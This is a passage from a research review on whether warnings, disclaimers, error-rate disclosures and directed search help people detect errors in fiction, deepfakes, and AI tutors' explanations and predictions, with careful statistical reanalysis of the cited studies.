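Warnings were least effective with fiction. The stories in Marsh and Fazio's *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) contradicted some relatively well-known facts, and the researchers later tested whether readers had picked up the errors. In the first experiment, warning students about errors in the stories (level 3) did not make them rely on the stories any less. In the second, all the students were warned, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the prose in case hard sentences had left no attention for checking. Using stories written for twelve-year-olds did not reduce students' reliance on them either.

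In the third experiment, readers had to look for errors after every sentence. This directed search (level 4) did reduce the number of false facts that people later gave as answers. Even so, people repeated 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on the blog OnFiction.

A warning protected Greene's witnesses but not Marsh and Fazio's readers, perhaps because the readers had a harder task. The witnesses had seen the event themselves, and the warning concerned a single report of it. The readers had to check passing remarks against everything they knew about the world while following a plot they had no reason to expect to be true. Dreyer thinks people stop thinking critically when they read fiction. Alternatively, they may intend to check and then forget, which would explain why the probes worked where the warning had failed. The experiments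 don't show which explanation is right, but forgetting would be more worrying for AI explanations, because a student doing homework is also busy with something else.

### Deepfakes with and without a warning

Fake videos pose a different problem, because viewers usually have no memory of the real event to compare them with. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) used a skilful deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise, made by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. Participants were UK adults with an average age of about 45, and roughly a third had heard of deepfakes. They all first watched a one-minute excerpt from a real interview, so that they knew how Cruise looks and speaks, and then watched five more videos.

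| People | Videos | Told beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Five real | Nothing about fakes | 34.1% reported something odd |
| 354 | Four real, one deepfake | Nothing about fakes | 32.9% reported something odd |
| 365 | Four real, one deepfake | At least one is a deepfake | 21.6% picked out only the deepfake |

The first two groups watched at level 1, and the researchers asked only afterwards whether they had found anything out of the ordinary and, if so, in which videos. The researchers told the third group what kind of flaw to expect and that there was at least one, and people then had to say which videos were fake. This is directed search, although Lewis and colleagues call the instruction a content warning. It is level 5 rather than level 4 because people knew the kind of flaw, though not which video had it. In both groups that saw the deepfake, 20% of the videos were flawed.

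Comparing the unwarned groups gives no evidence that the deepfake made people more suspicious, but the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way, so a small effect is possible. People who reported something odd most often pointed to the second video, which was real. Among those who had seen the deepfake, it was the next most common choice, so a few of them probably did notice it. The 32.9% figure counts everyone in that group who found anything odd in any of the five videos, so the share who noticed something about the deepfake must be lower.

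In the warned group, 21.6% of participants correctly identified the deepfake, about twice what guessing would produce. Someone who picks one video at random will be right 20% of the time, but only 55% of the group picked a single video. The other 45% picked two or more, so they wrongly accused at least one real video and could not count as correct. If the 55% had been guessing, only 11% of the whole group would have been right. Among those who picked one video, 39.3% picked the deepfake.

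Getting all five videos right is also a demanding standard. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video independently with 65% accuracy would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a score of 21.6% corresponds to about 74% accuracy per video. The true figure could be different, since people who have just been told that at least one video is fake probably don't judge each one independently.

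Comparing 32.9% with 21.6% therefore doesn't show that the warning made detection worse. The first figure could include viewers who only disliked the lighting in a real interview, and the second leaves out viewers who spotted the deepfake but also suspected a real video. To calculate a detection gap, we would need the percentage of each group that named the deepfake, whatever else they named. For the warned group, this is between 22%, if none of those who picked several videos included the deepfake, and 67%, if all of them did.

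Lewis and colleagues see the 45% who picked several videos as suggestive evidence that warnings make people skeptical of authentic content. The instruction alone could have produced this result, because the phrase "at least one" prompts people to look for a second fake. The study also had no group that got the warning and saw only real videos, which would have shown how much suspicion the warning creates when there is nothing to find.

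In the unwarned groups, which provide a cleaner comparison, people who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 points more likely to report something odd, and younger people also reported more. Neither the aware nor the younger people were reliably better at telling whether a deepfake was present. They were more suspicious in general, like the student in the first section whose warning raised her hits and false alarms equally. In the warned group, confidence and prior awareness didn't predict who got the answer right, and older people did slightly better.

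### Better detection or more suspicion?

Other researchers have found the same spread of suspicion more directly. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which a general message that deepfakes exist (level 3) made people disbelieve the accompanying video clips, whether real or fake. They also cite Clayton and colleagues (2020) and Freeze and colleagues (2021), who found that general warnings about misinformation can reduce trust in true headlines and articles as well as false ones. Specific warnings, such as a tag on a particular story, avoid at least some of this undue distrust because readers can see which item to doubt, but readers then don't have to detect the misinformation themselves.

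A warning that lowers trust in both true and false information hasn't necessarily failed. Its success depends on which loses more trust, and even then on how we weigh hits against false alarms. Suppose a student reads 100 explanations from the statistics tutor, 10 of them flawed, and a warning raises her hit rate from 40% to 60% and her false alarm rate from 10% to 20%.

| | No warning | After a warning |
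|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 30 points | 40 points |
| Flawed explanations flagged (of 10) | 4 | 6 |
| Sound explanations flagged (of 90) | 9 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 25% |
| Flawed explanations among those accepted | 6 of 87 (7%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |

Her discernment improves by 10 points, and the explanations she accepts are a little more reliable. But her flags have become less reliable, because three out of four now fall on a sound explanation. The share of flags that are right follows from Bayes' theorem, which Lewis and colleagues use in their own model of warnings. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the prevalence, it is

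*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a given prevalence, this share depends only on the ratio of *h* to *f*. The warning raised hits by half but doubled false alarms, so the ratio fell from 4 to 3. The flags would therefore become less reliable at any prevalence. If half the explanations were flawed, the share would fall from 80% to 75%.

The warning increases the total number of mistakes when flaws are rare and reduces it when they are common. With 10 flawed explanations in 100, the student makes 15 mistakes without a warning (6 misses and 9 false alarms) and 22 with one. With 50 in 100, she makes 35 without a warning and 30 with one. The totals are equal when one third of the explanations are flawed. Below that, the warning is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than a false alarm. At 10%, it prevents two misses but adds nine false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 4.5 times as bad.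 This assumes that she catches the same proportion of flaws when they are rare, but Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, found lower detection when fakes were scarce.

Even the improvement in discernment depends on the measure. Psychologists often use *d′* ("d-prime") instead of subtracting one rate from the other. They assume that suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve, and estimate how far apart the curves for flawed and sound items are. For this student, *d′* rises only from 1.03 to 1.09. On that measure, the warning has barely improved her ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, and has mostly made her flag items at a lower level of suspicion. So one researcher could report better discernment and another a shift towards suspicion from the same data, without either making an arithmetical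 error.

The best evidence that warnings can be selective comes from eyewitness memory. In Blank and Launay's analysis, a late warning improved memory for details people had been misled about by 11.8 points and reduced it for other details by only 3.3. General warnings about news and deepfakes look much less selective. The studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation is certain, but a plausible one is that witnesses who doubt a detail can try to remember what they saw. Viewers who start to doubt a convincing video of Tom Cruise have only the video to go on, so they are likely to doubt real videos too.

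### What carries over to AI explanations

On this account, the effect of a warning should depend on what the reader already knows. A statistics lecturer who reads the tutor's false definition of the p-value is in a similar position to the witnesses. A reminder that the tutor makes mistakes may be enough to make her compare the definition with the one she knows. Her student is closer to the people watching the deepfake. He may distrust the definition, but he would have as much reason to distrust the correct sentences around it. He can still catch contradictions and arithmetic errors, and he can check the definition in a textbook or online if the warning prompts him to.

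These warnings also differ from standing disclaimers in timing. Participants usually read the warning just before the text or just before the test, and it referred to that text. Greene's participants heard the remark about the inexperienced cadet once, and it concerned a single report. A standing disclaimer similarly mentions a fallible source and possible errors, but it can appear under every answer for months, so we can't infer its effect from the early-warning results.

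The research probably applies most directly to corrections. AI tutors sometimes withdraw a statement because the user objects or a later answer contradicts it. Ecker and colleagues' results suggest that an apology and a retraction won't stop students from using a faulty definition, and that they are more likely to drop it if the tutor also supplies the right one. Those results come from a story about a minibus, so applying them to a technical concept is an extrapolation, and a student who has already solved four problems with the wrong definition may find it harder to give up.

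The detection rates from these studies don't carry over to AI explanations. Tousignant's 7% detection rate comes from a single false hair colour in a text that students were reading for its style, and no forewarned group read the same text. Lewis and colleagues had unwarned and warned groups but asked them different questions. Greene's team compared forewarned and unwarned readers of the same false details, but measured what they remembered afterwards instead of what they noticed.

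## Do general warnings help people catch AI errors?

General warnings, which tell people only that an AI's output may contain errors, are at level 3. Researchers have tested such warnings in several randomised experiments, with conflicting results. Only three of these experiments gave people AI explanations: one with medical students, one built partly on questions from a law-school admission test, and one in a computer science classroom. The others gave people short answers, labels or guesses without explanations.

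### Warnings on answers that people rate

The most encouraging result comes from Nahar and colleagues, who had people rate the accuracy of short ChatGPT answers, with or without a notice that the answers might be inaccurate. Each person saw six true answers, six with a subtle fabrication and six with a blatant one. For one question, a colour was white in the true answer, a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version, and neon green in the blatant version, which added that space agencies were keeping it secret.

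| Type of answer | Average rating, no notice | Average rating, notice | Hit rate, no notice | Hit rate, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The hit rates count a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a flag. The notice raised them by about 6 points for subtle inventions and 9 for blatant ones. Ratings of true answers didn't fall, which suggests that people became better at telling true answers from false ones rather than more suspicious of everything. We can't calculate discernment because the only figure for true answers combines both groups. People rated 72% of true answers accurate, and the other 28% includes "unsure" ratings as well as false alarms.

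The group without the notice was at level 2, because it rated accuracy too. It may have been at level 3, since the ethics statement says that participants were "fully informed" that the texts could include invented content. If they learned this before the task, the notice only repeated an earlier warning, and the experiment may understate the effect of a first warning.

However, two thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, so greater suspicion was usually justified. With a chatbot that is rarely wrong, even a rise in false alarms too small for this experiment to detect could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

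### Warnings before advice that people can follow

People usually act on AI output without rating it first. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested whether warnings change what people do with advice. Participants played clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI put a label above each picture, with no explanation. It was wrong on 10 of the 60 pictures, the ones with one particular 60:40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its error.

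In two of the three experiments, with 198 and 243 people, everyone who worked with the AI first read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The unwarned groups were close to level 1, because nobody mentioned AI errors or asked them to assess the advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture the AI got wrong.

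| | No warning | Warning | Warning, never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 people, AI on | 30% | 17% | – |
| 198 people, AI off | 28% | 14% | – |
| 243 people, AI on | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| 243 people, AI off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

In the smaller experiment, the warning helped people catch errors. Those who were warned rejected wrong labels 83% of the time, compared with 70% for those who weren't. On pictures with the opposite mix of cells, which the AI labelled correctly, both groups rejected the label 6% of the time, so the warning didn't make people more likely to reject correct labels.

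The larger experiment repeated the procedure and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. This time, warned people followed wrong labels almost as often as unwarned people. Although the task was easy, both groups made far more mistakes than the group without the AI.

Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with protecting people's later decisions, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group made significantly more mistakes than the group that had never used it. But testing the warning requires comparing warned with unwarned people, and those two groups did not differ significantly, so the fall from 24% to 15% is suggestive at most. The warning also did not reliably stop people in any of the three experiments from extending the AI's error to new, ambiguous pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

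In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told their 131 participants outright to be sceptical. Across four small experiments, participants either sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did the task once alone and once with labels from a simulated AI, again without explanations. About 20% of the labels were wrong overall, and more than half were wrong in the worst stretch.

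The researchers told both groups that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, so both were at level 3. They encouraged one group to use the AI's classifications. They told the other group to use them cautiously, adding that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors and that people should decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
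|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 54% | 56% |
| Right labels rejected | 14% | 15% |

Peters and Scharlau conclude that the sceptical instruction tended to make performance worse. The AI's labels raised *d′* by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. This difference is too small to be evidence of harm, since the margins of error overlap and one of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction. The sceptical group gained slightly less from right labels but did not reliably lose less from wrong ones. In an article by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, Peters says the instruction had "hardly any impact" on people's use of the advice, which describes the results better.

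Participants reported less trust in the AI after a stretch of poor accuracy, and their trust did not recover when its accuracy did. Yet they performed as well with the AI after that stretch as before it, so their lower trust doesn't seem to have changed how they used its labels.

### Disclaimers on explanations

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of a real standing disclaimer. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three descriptions of patients, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. In one of the trial's two arms, the feedback came with a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

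This trial measured students' willingness to take advice, not whether the warning helped them detect flaws. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so there was no known error to catch and no hit rate, false alarm rate or prevalence to report. A student who rejected the explanation wasn't necessarily right. The warning's effect on willingness to take advice is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so from a starting rate of 15.3%, the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of changes.

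In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used questions with right answers. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. People answered alone, saw advice from an LLM with an explanation supporting it, and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and went on to say that the AI might lack information about the user's context. The disclaimer asked people to check the advice but only hinted that it might contain errors. Level 3 is still the closest match because nobody had to report anything.

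The main measure was how often people switched to advice that would improve their answer, divided by how often they switched to advice that wouldn't. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, and people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong. On the jars, it made people move less towards the AI's estimate, but they were no better at choosing when to move towards it.

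The LSAT result is the best evidence that a general warning can help people use AI explanations selectively, but the evidence is not strong. Each person answered only two LSAT questions, which left about 170 usable answers per group. The disclaimer did not significantly change how many questions people got right in the end. The researchers also measured only which advice people followed, so we don't know whether anyone who resisted a wrong answer had found the faulty step in the argument for it.

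*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied naturally occurring errors in a university databases course, where 199 students had access to a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to double-check its accuracy. Students answered one difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor performed poorly on the question, and revising lowered students' scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1. But their confidence in their answers rose by an average of almost one point on a seven-point scale.

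Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Those with reminders also wrote longer messages, 26 words on average instead of 22, perhaps because they gave the tutor more detail or challenged its answers. But the researchers produced the reminders by changing the tutor's instructions, which could have altered the rest of its replies. Because each student had a different conversation, the experiment doesn't show how common errors were or what share of them students caught.

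### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

A warning can also include the AI's error rate. Such a warning belongs at level 5 because it tells people roughly how many errors to expect, though not where they are.

In another experiment, Vicente and Matute told some students that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" and others that 80% were correct. They told a third group nothing about its accuracy. The 175 students classified tissue pictures as before, with labels that were wrong 17% of the time. On the pictures with wrong labels, students who were told that 20% were wrong made mistakes 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those told nothing.

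The groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ reliably, so the data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, who found that either wording made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

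In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's accuracy. Their 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guess for each of five transcripts, without an explanation, and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

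| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched to its answer about equally often regardless of how accurate it was. Telling them the accuracy made them switch less often to the answers of the two weaker advisers and had no reliable effect with the strongest. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people what accuracy they had expected, and the average guess was about 60% in every group. Disclosure therefore reduced reliance where the AI was less accurate than people had assumed.

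The effect on accuracy is less clear. Disclosure clearly improved final accuracy only with the 40% adviser. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know its quality lost about five points by consulting it, while informed people lost nothing. The researchers treat this as a benefit of disclosure, but the two groups finished almost level, at 26% and 25%, because the uninformed group had happened to start higher.

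People can use an AI's error rate to decide how much to rely on it overall, but not to work out which of its answers to reject. If an adviser picks the right one of three contestants on only one transcript in five, which is worse than chance, someone who knows this can do well by ignoring it completely. But a student would be foolish to ignore an AI tutor that is right 93% of the time, and knowing its error rate doesn't help the student tell a false definition of the p-value from the true sentences around it.

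### Why do the results disagree?

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Vicente and Matute used the same general warning in two experiments, and the rate at which people followed wrong labels fell by 12.5 points in one and 3 in the other. Individual scores varied so much that a gap of this size is unsurprising. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a drop of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. A modest benefit fits both experiments better than the idea that the warning worked once and then failed.

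Another possibility is that warnings help only people who can judge the item for themselves, as the research on eyewitnesses and deepfakes suggested. The LSAT and jar tasks come closest to testing this, because the same people saw the same disclaimer on both. People can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's text, but they can't check a bean count when some of the beans are hidden. The disclaimer improved people's choices only on the LSAT, but the tasks also differed in format and scoring, so the difference may have another cause.

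Other experiments suggest the same. Many of Nahar and colleagues' participants could find clues in the answers themselves, and 58% said they had judged content to be invented because it contained logical errors. The people whom Peters and Scharlau told to be sceptical had less evidence to use. Participants in that study averaged a *d′* of 0.95 when working alone, equivalent to about 68% correct on a task where guessing gives 50%. Even if they doubted a label, they might not have had a much better answer of their own.

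But being able to judge the pictures is clearly not enough. In the 243-person tissue experiment, people without the AI were wrong on 4% of the critical pictures, while warned people who saw its wrong labels were wrong on 32%. The warned people could have got nearly all of them right by ignoring the label and looking at the cells. These experiments therefore support ability as one condition for a warning to work, but only indirectly, because none of them taught the relevant knowledge to a randomly chosen group and then varied the warning.

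A warning's wording explains less of its effect than we might expect. Stating a 20% error rate reduced mistakes on wrongly labelled tissue pictures from 29% to 13%. The general warning reduced them from 30% to 17% in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. These experiments used different participants, so they can't show that a number works better than a general statement. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail might help more, since they narrow down what to check.

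The prominence of the warnings doesn't explain the mixed results either. Kıyak and colleagues displayed their warning prominently with the feedback and found no effect. In the tissue experiments, participants saw the warning once, on a separate screen before the task, and it had at least some success. Peters and Scharlau suggest that a disclaimer may work better if people see it throughout, and point to the databases course, where every reply from the tutor came with a reminder. This remains a conjecture until a study compares showing the same warning once with showing it continuously.

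The choice of outcome matters more. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the notice lowered people's ratings of invented answers and led them to click "dislike" more often, but it had no detectable effect on how often the same people clicked "like" or "share" on the same answers. A researcher who had recorded only shares would have concluded that the warning failed. Kıyak and colleagues found a hint of something similar. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not, although this difference could be due to chance.

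How much people say a warning influenced them is another separate outcome. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants said disclaimers on advisory paragraphs were moderately influential on average, but their trust in the paragraphs was high, at 3.94 out of 5. People can sincerely report taking a disclaimer into account while still believing all the text above it.

Differences in what the experiments measured can't explain all of the disagreement, because warnings improved decisions in some experiments and not in others. Another explanation may be that a warning changes behaviour only if it tells people something they didn't already believe. The game-show experiment supports this for error rates, since disclosing them reduced reliance only on advisers that were worse than people had expected. For general warnings, the explanation is plausible but untested. The unwarned people in the tissue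 experiments had read only that AI can reduce human error, so the warning corrected a one-sided introduction. Peters and Scharlau's neutral group, by contrast, already knew that the AI could be wrong. Kıyak and colleagues think that their medical students trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower its credibility further. The students moved towards its advice about half as much as people typically do with advice in such experiments.

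There is some evidence against this explanation too. In the experiment on error rates, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true 17% than that of either informed group, yet they had followed its wrong labels most often. In the 198-person experiment, 82% of the unwarned people said at the end that they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 93% of those who were warned. Most of the unwarned group had apparently noticed that the AI made mistakes and still followed it on 30% of the pictures where it was wrong. They may have realised too late, or they may have known that it made errors without recognising the one in front of them. A warning could still help such people, even if it tells them nothing new, if it prompts them to look at the cells before the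 label.

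## What changes when people are asked to search or told what to look for?

After a general warning, people still have to decide whether to check an explanation and which part to check. If they are asked to find errors (level 4), they know they should check, and a hint about the errors themselves (level 5) narrows down where to look. Both can greatly increase detection, but the size of the increase depends on what else people have to do and whether they are able to find the error at all.

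### When searching is the whole task

The undergraduates in the level 4 experiment by Zhou and colleagues had nothing to do but check ten maths solutions, nine of them flawed, with no time limit. The researchers varied only the display:

- Plain text gave the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text showed one step at a time, with the numbers in colour and a summary of the problem alongside.
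- The code format turned each step into a line of simplified program code.
- The graph drew each quantity as a box and joined the boxes with lines for the operations.

| Format | Right verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

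The verdict scores include the one sound solution, so they aren't pure hit rates, but we can calculate limits for the hit rates. With plain text, the hit rate was between about 71%, if nobody flagged the sound solution, and about 82%, if everybody did. With the graph, it was between 84% and 95%. The ranges don't overlap, so people caught more flaws with the graph however often they flagged the sound solution. The false alarm rate is hard to estimate because each person judged only one sound solution, which gives about 31 such judgments per format.

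All three interactive formats reliably beat plain text, but they did not reliably differ from one another, and the differences in time could be due to chance. The paper also gives the same overall test result for verdicts, located steps and times, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The separate comparisons with plain text are more convincing, but we can't tell from them which feature helped, because the interactive formats shared several, including the colours and the summary.

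Similar students given the same instruction about the same errors found the faulty step 66% of the time with one display and 85% with another. Anyone measuring a detection gap therefore has to keep both the display and the flaws the same.

### Reporting errors while learning

Li and colleagues also asked people to report errors, but their participants had come to learn statistics and used the chatbot when they wanted while working through practice problems. They had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even with a report button, a bonus and reference material.

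The errors badly hurt learners' performance on practice problems. According to Stevens News, learners who encountered them got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot did not make these errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. It also makes it unlikely that most learners noticed the errors but didn't press the button, because a learner who spotted a false definition could look up the right one. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability to learn the subject.

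The learners' accounts help explain the low rate. Some checked a response only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a reasonable way to save effort in a familiar subject, but it doesn't work for beginners. Others accepted answers because they thought the chatbot knew better than they did. Its fluent, confident style encouraged this impression.

People who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. They may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to report errors. The Stevens News account doesn't include the false alarm rate, which would settle this, or the share of responses that were flawed. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while women and people with less knowledge of statistics lost more on the practice problems. How often a group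 reports errors is therefore only a rough guide to how much the errors harm it.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix the problem with two changes to the chatbot: shorter responses and expressions of uncertainty. The researchers again measured how well learners detected errors, so the learners were presumably at level 4 again.

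Shorter responses helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This fits Glenberg and colleagues' earlier finding that students caught fewer contradictions in longer texts. Learners with shorter responses did not consult the textbook or the internet more often, so they probably read the response more closely. That would explain why the benefit appeared for faulty logic, which a reader can sometimes detect from the text alone.

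The second chatbot expressed uncertainty in every response. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty, like a stated error rate, doesn't show which answers are wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

### Why the two results can't be compared directly

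The experiments differ in almost every respect, so the gap between 66% and 15% can't be attributed only to having something else to do.

| | Zhou and colleagues, plain text | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Judge each solution | Learn statistics and solve problems |
| How people responded | A verdict on every solution | A report button they could ignore |
| Subject | School arithmetic | New to many of them |
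| Flaws | One faulty step in a short solution | False facts about the topic |
| Material for a check | The problem, on the same screen | Often a textbook or a search |
| Result | Located 66% of faulty steps | About a 15% chance of reporting an error |

Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. The undergraduates also encountered an error in nearly every solution, so they soon had good reason to expect one. Because the learners could ignore the button, those who didn't report an error may never have looked for one, or may have looked and seen nothing wrong.

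In one of the Moses-illusion experiments by Kamas and colleagues, students who also had to answer the questions had a hit rate 22 points lower than students who only searched for errors. If a second task lowers the hit rate by a similar amount with AI explanations, it would account for less than half of the 51-point gap here. The most obvious explanation for the rest is the learners' lack of knowledge.

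### Pointing to the odd case

A request to search doesn't tell people where to look. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Microsoft researchers Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested nearly the reverse, a message that drew attention to something peculiar without mentioning errors. They asked people to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

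The simplest version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $350,000 to the price for each bathroom. It badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Some people saw the model's formula, which counts as an AI explanation, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula described the model accurately, so the flaw was in the price, not the explanation.

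In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who didn't, even though the formula showed why the price was too high. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they had heard of the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse.

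The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing the strange layout. The first two experiments could not settle this, because people there had also guessed what the model would predict, and those guesses may have pulled their own estimates up or down. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing and tested the idea directly. Its procedure was as follows:

1. The 800 participants practised on five apartments, seeing the model's price and then the real one.
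2. They priced five more ordinary apartments, rating each time how confident they were that the model was right.
3. They then priced two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and an ordinary one in between. One of the odd apartments measured 726 square feet and the other only 350.
4. Half of the participants saw a red message with each odd apartment. It said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and asked them to take this into account.

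The researchers also varied, independently of the message, whether people saw the formula. Without the message, people were at level 2 because they had to judge whether the model was right. With it, they were closest to level 5 because they knew where the problem was, although nobody had told them the model was wrong. Two of the eight test apartments had a badly inflated price.

The message led people to move further from the model's price on both odd apartments. Among those who didn't see it, the formula was again a disadvantage. With the message, this disadvantage disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one, though some of it may have remained (p = 0.10).

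These results are consistent with the idea that people had missed the odd layout and could correct for it once they noticed. But the message also asked them to do something about it, so some may have lowered their price to comply, without concluding that the model was wrong. The outcome was an average difference in price, which can't be converted into a hit rate. The message also appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so we don't know whether it would have caused false alarms by leading people to abandon a good prediction for an unusual apartment.

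Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and alert users to them. Because the alerts would flag only unusual inputs, they wouldn't help users catch a mistake about an ordinary apartment.

### Knowing which false cue to suspect

Sometimes the flaw is in what a model has learned to rely on. Suppose that in a set of hand X-rays, every image of a child before puberty carries a particular hospital's tag. A model trained on these images to estimate age can do well by recognising the tag and ignoring the bones. The tag is a spurious signal, or false cue, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. A model that relies on the tag will fail on an older patient's X-ray that also carries it.

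To look for such cues, developers often use displays that show what a model's output depends on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether this works when people don't already know which cue to suspect. They trained models on images with an added tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the one linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

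The user study tested three kinds of AI explanation. The task was to use them to find a flaw in the model they explain. Heatmaps highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Concept displays, made with a method called TCAV, score how much the output depends on features that someone has chosen to test. The third kind shows the training images that most influenced the output.

The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The experimenters warned one group about potential false cues but not the other. The unwarned group was at level 2, because it had to judge whether the model was reliable. The warned group was closest to level 5, because it knew what kind of flaw to suspect.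 The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No display | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who knew nothing about false cues did not clearly reject the faulty model with any of the displays. Among those who did know about them, only the people given concept scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such displays can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are poor at revealing one that nobody suspects. Concept scores, for instance, include a score for the tag only if someone thinks to test it.

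This success looks smaller alongside the ratings of the sound model. With concept scores, telling people about false cues lowered the median for the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the median for the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. This looks more like general suspicion than better discernment, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to rule out a real improvement. People who had no display to check became more doubtful about the sound model instead, rating it 3 and the faulty model 4 once they were told about false cues.

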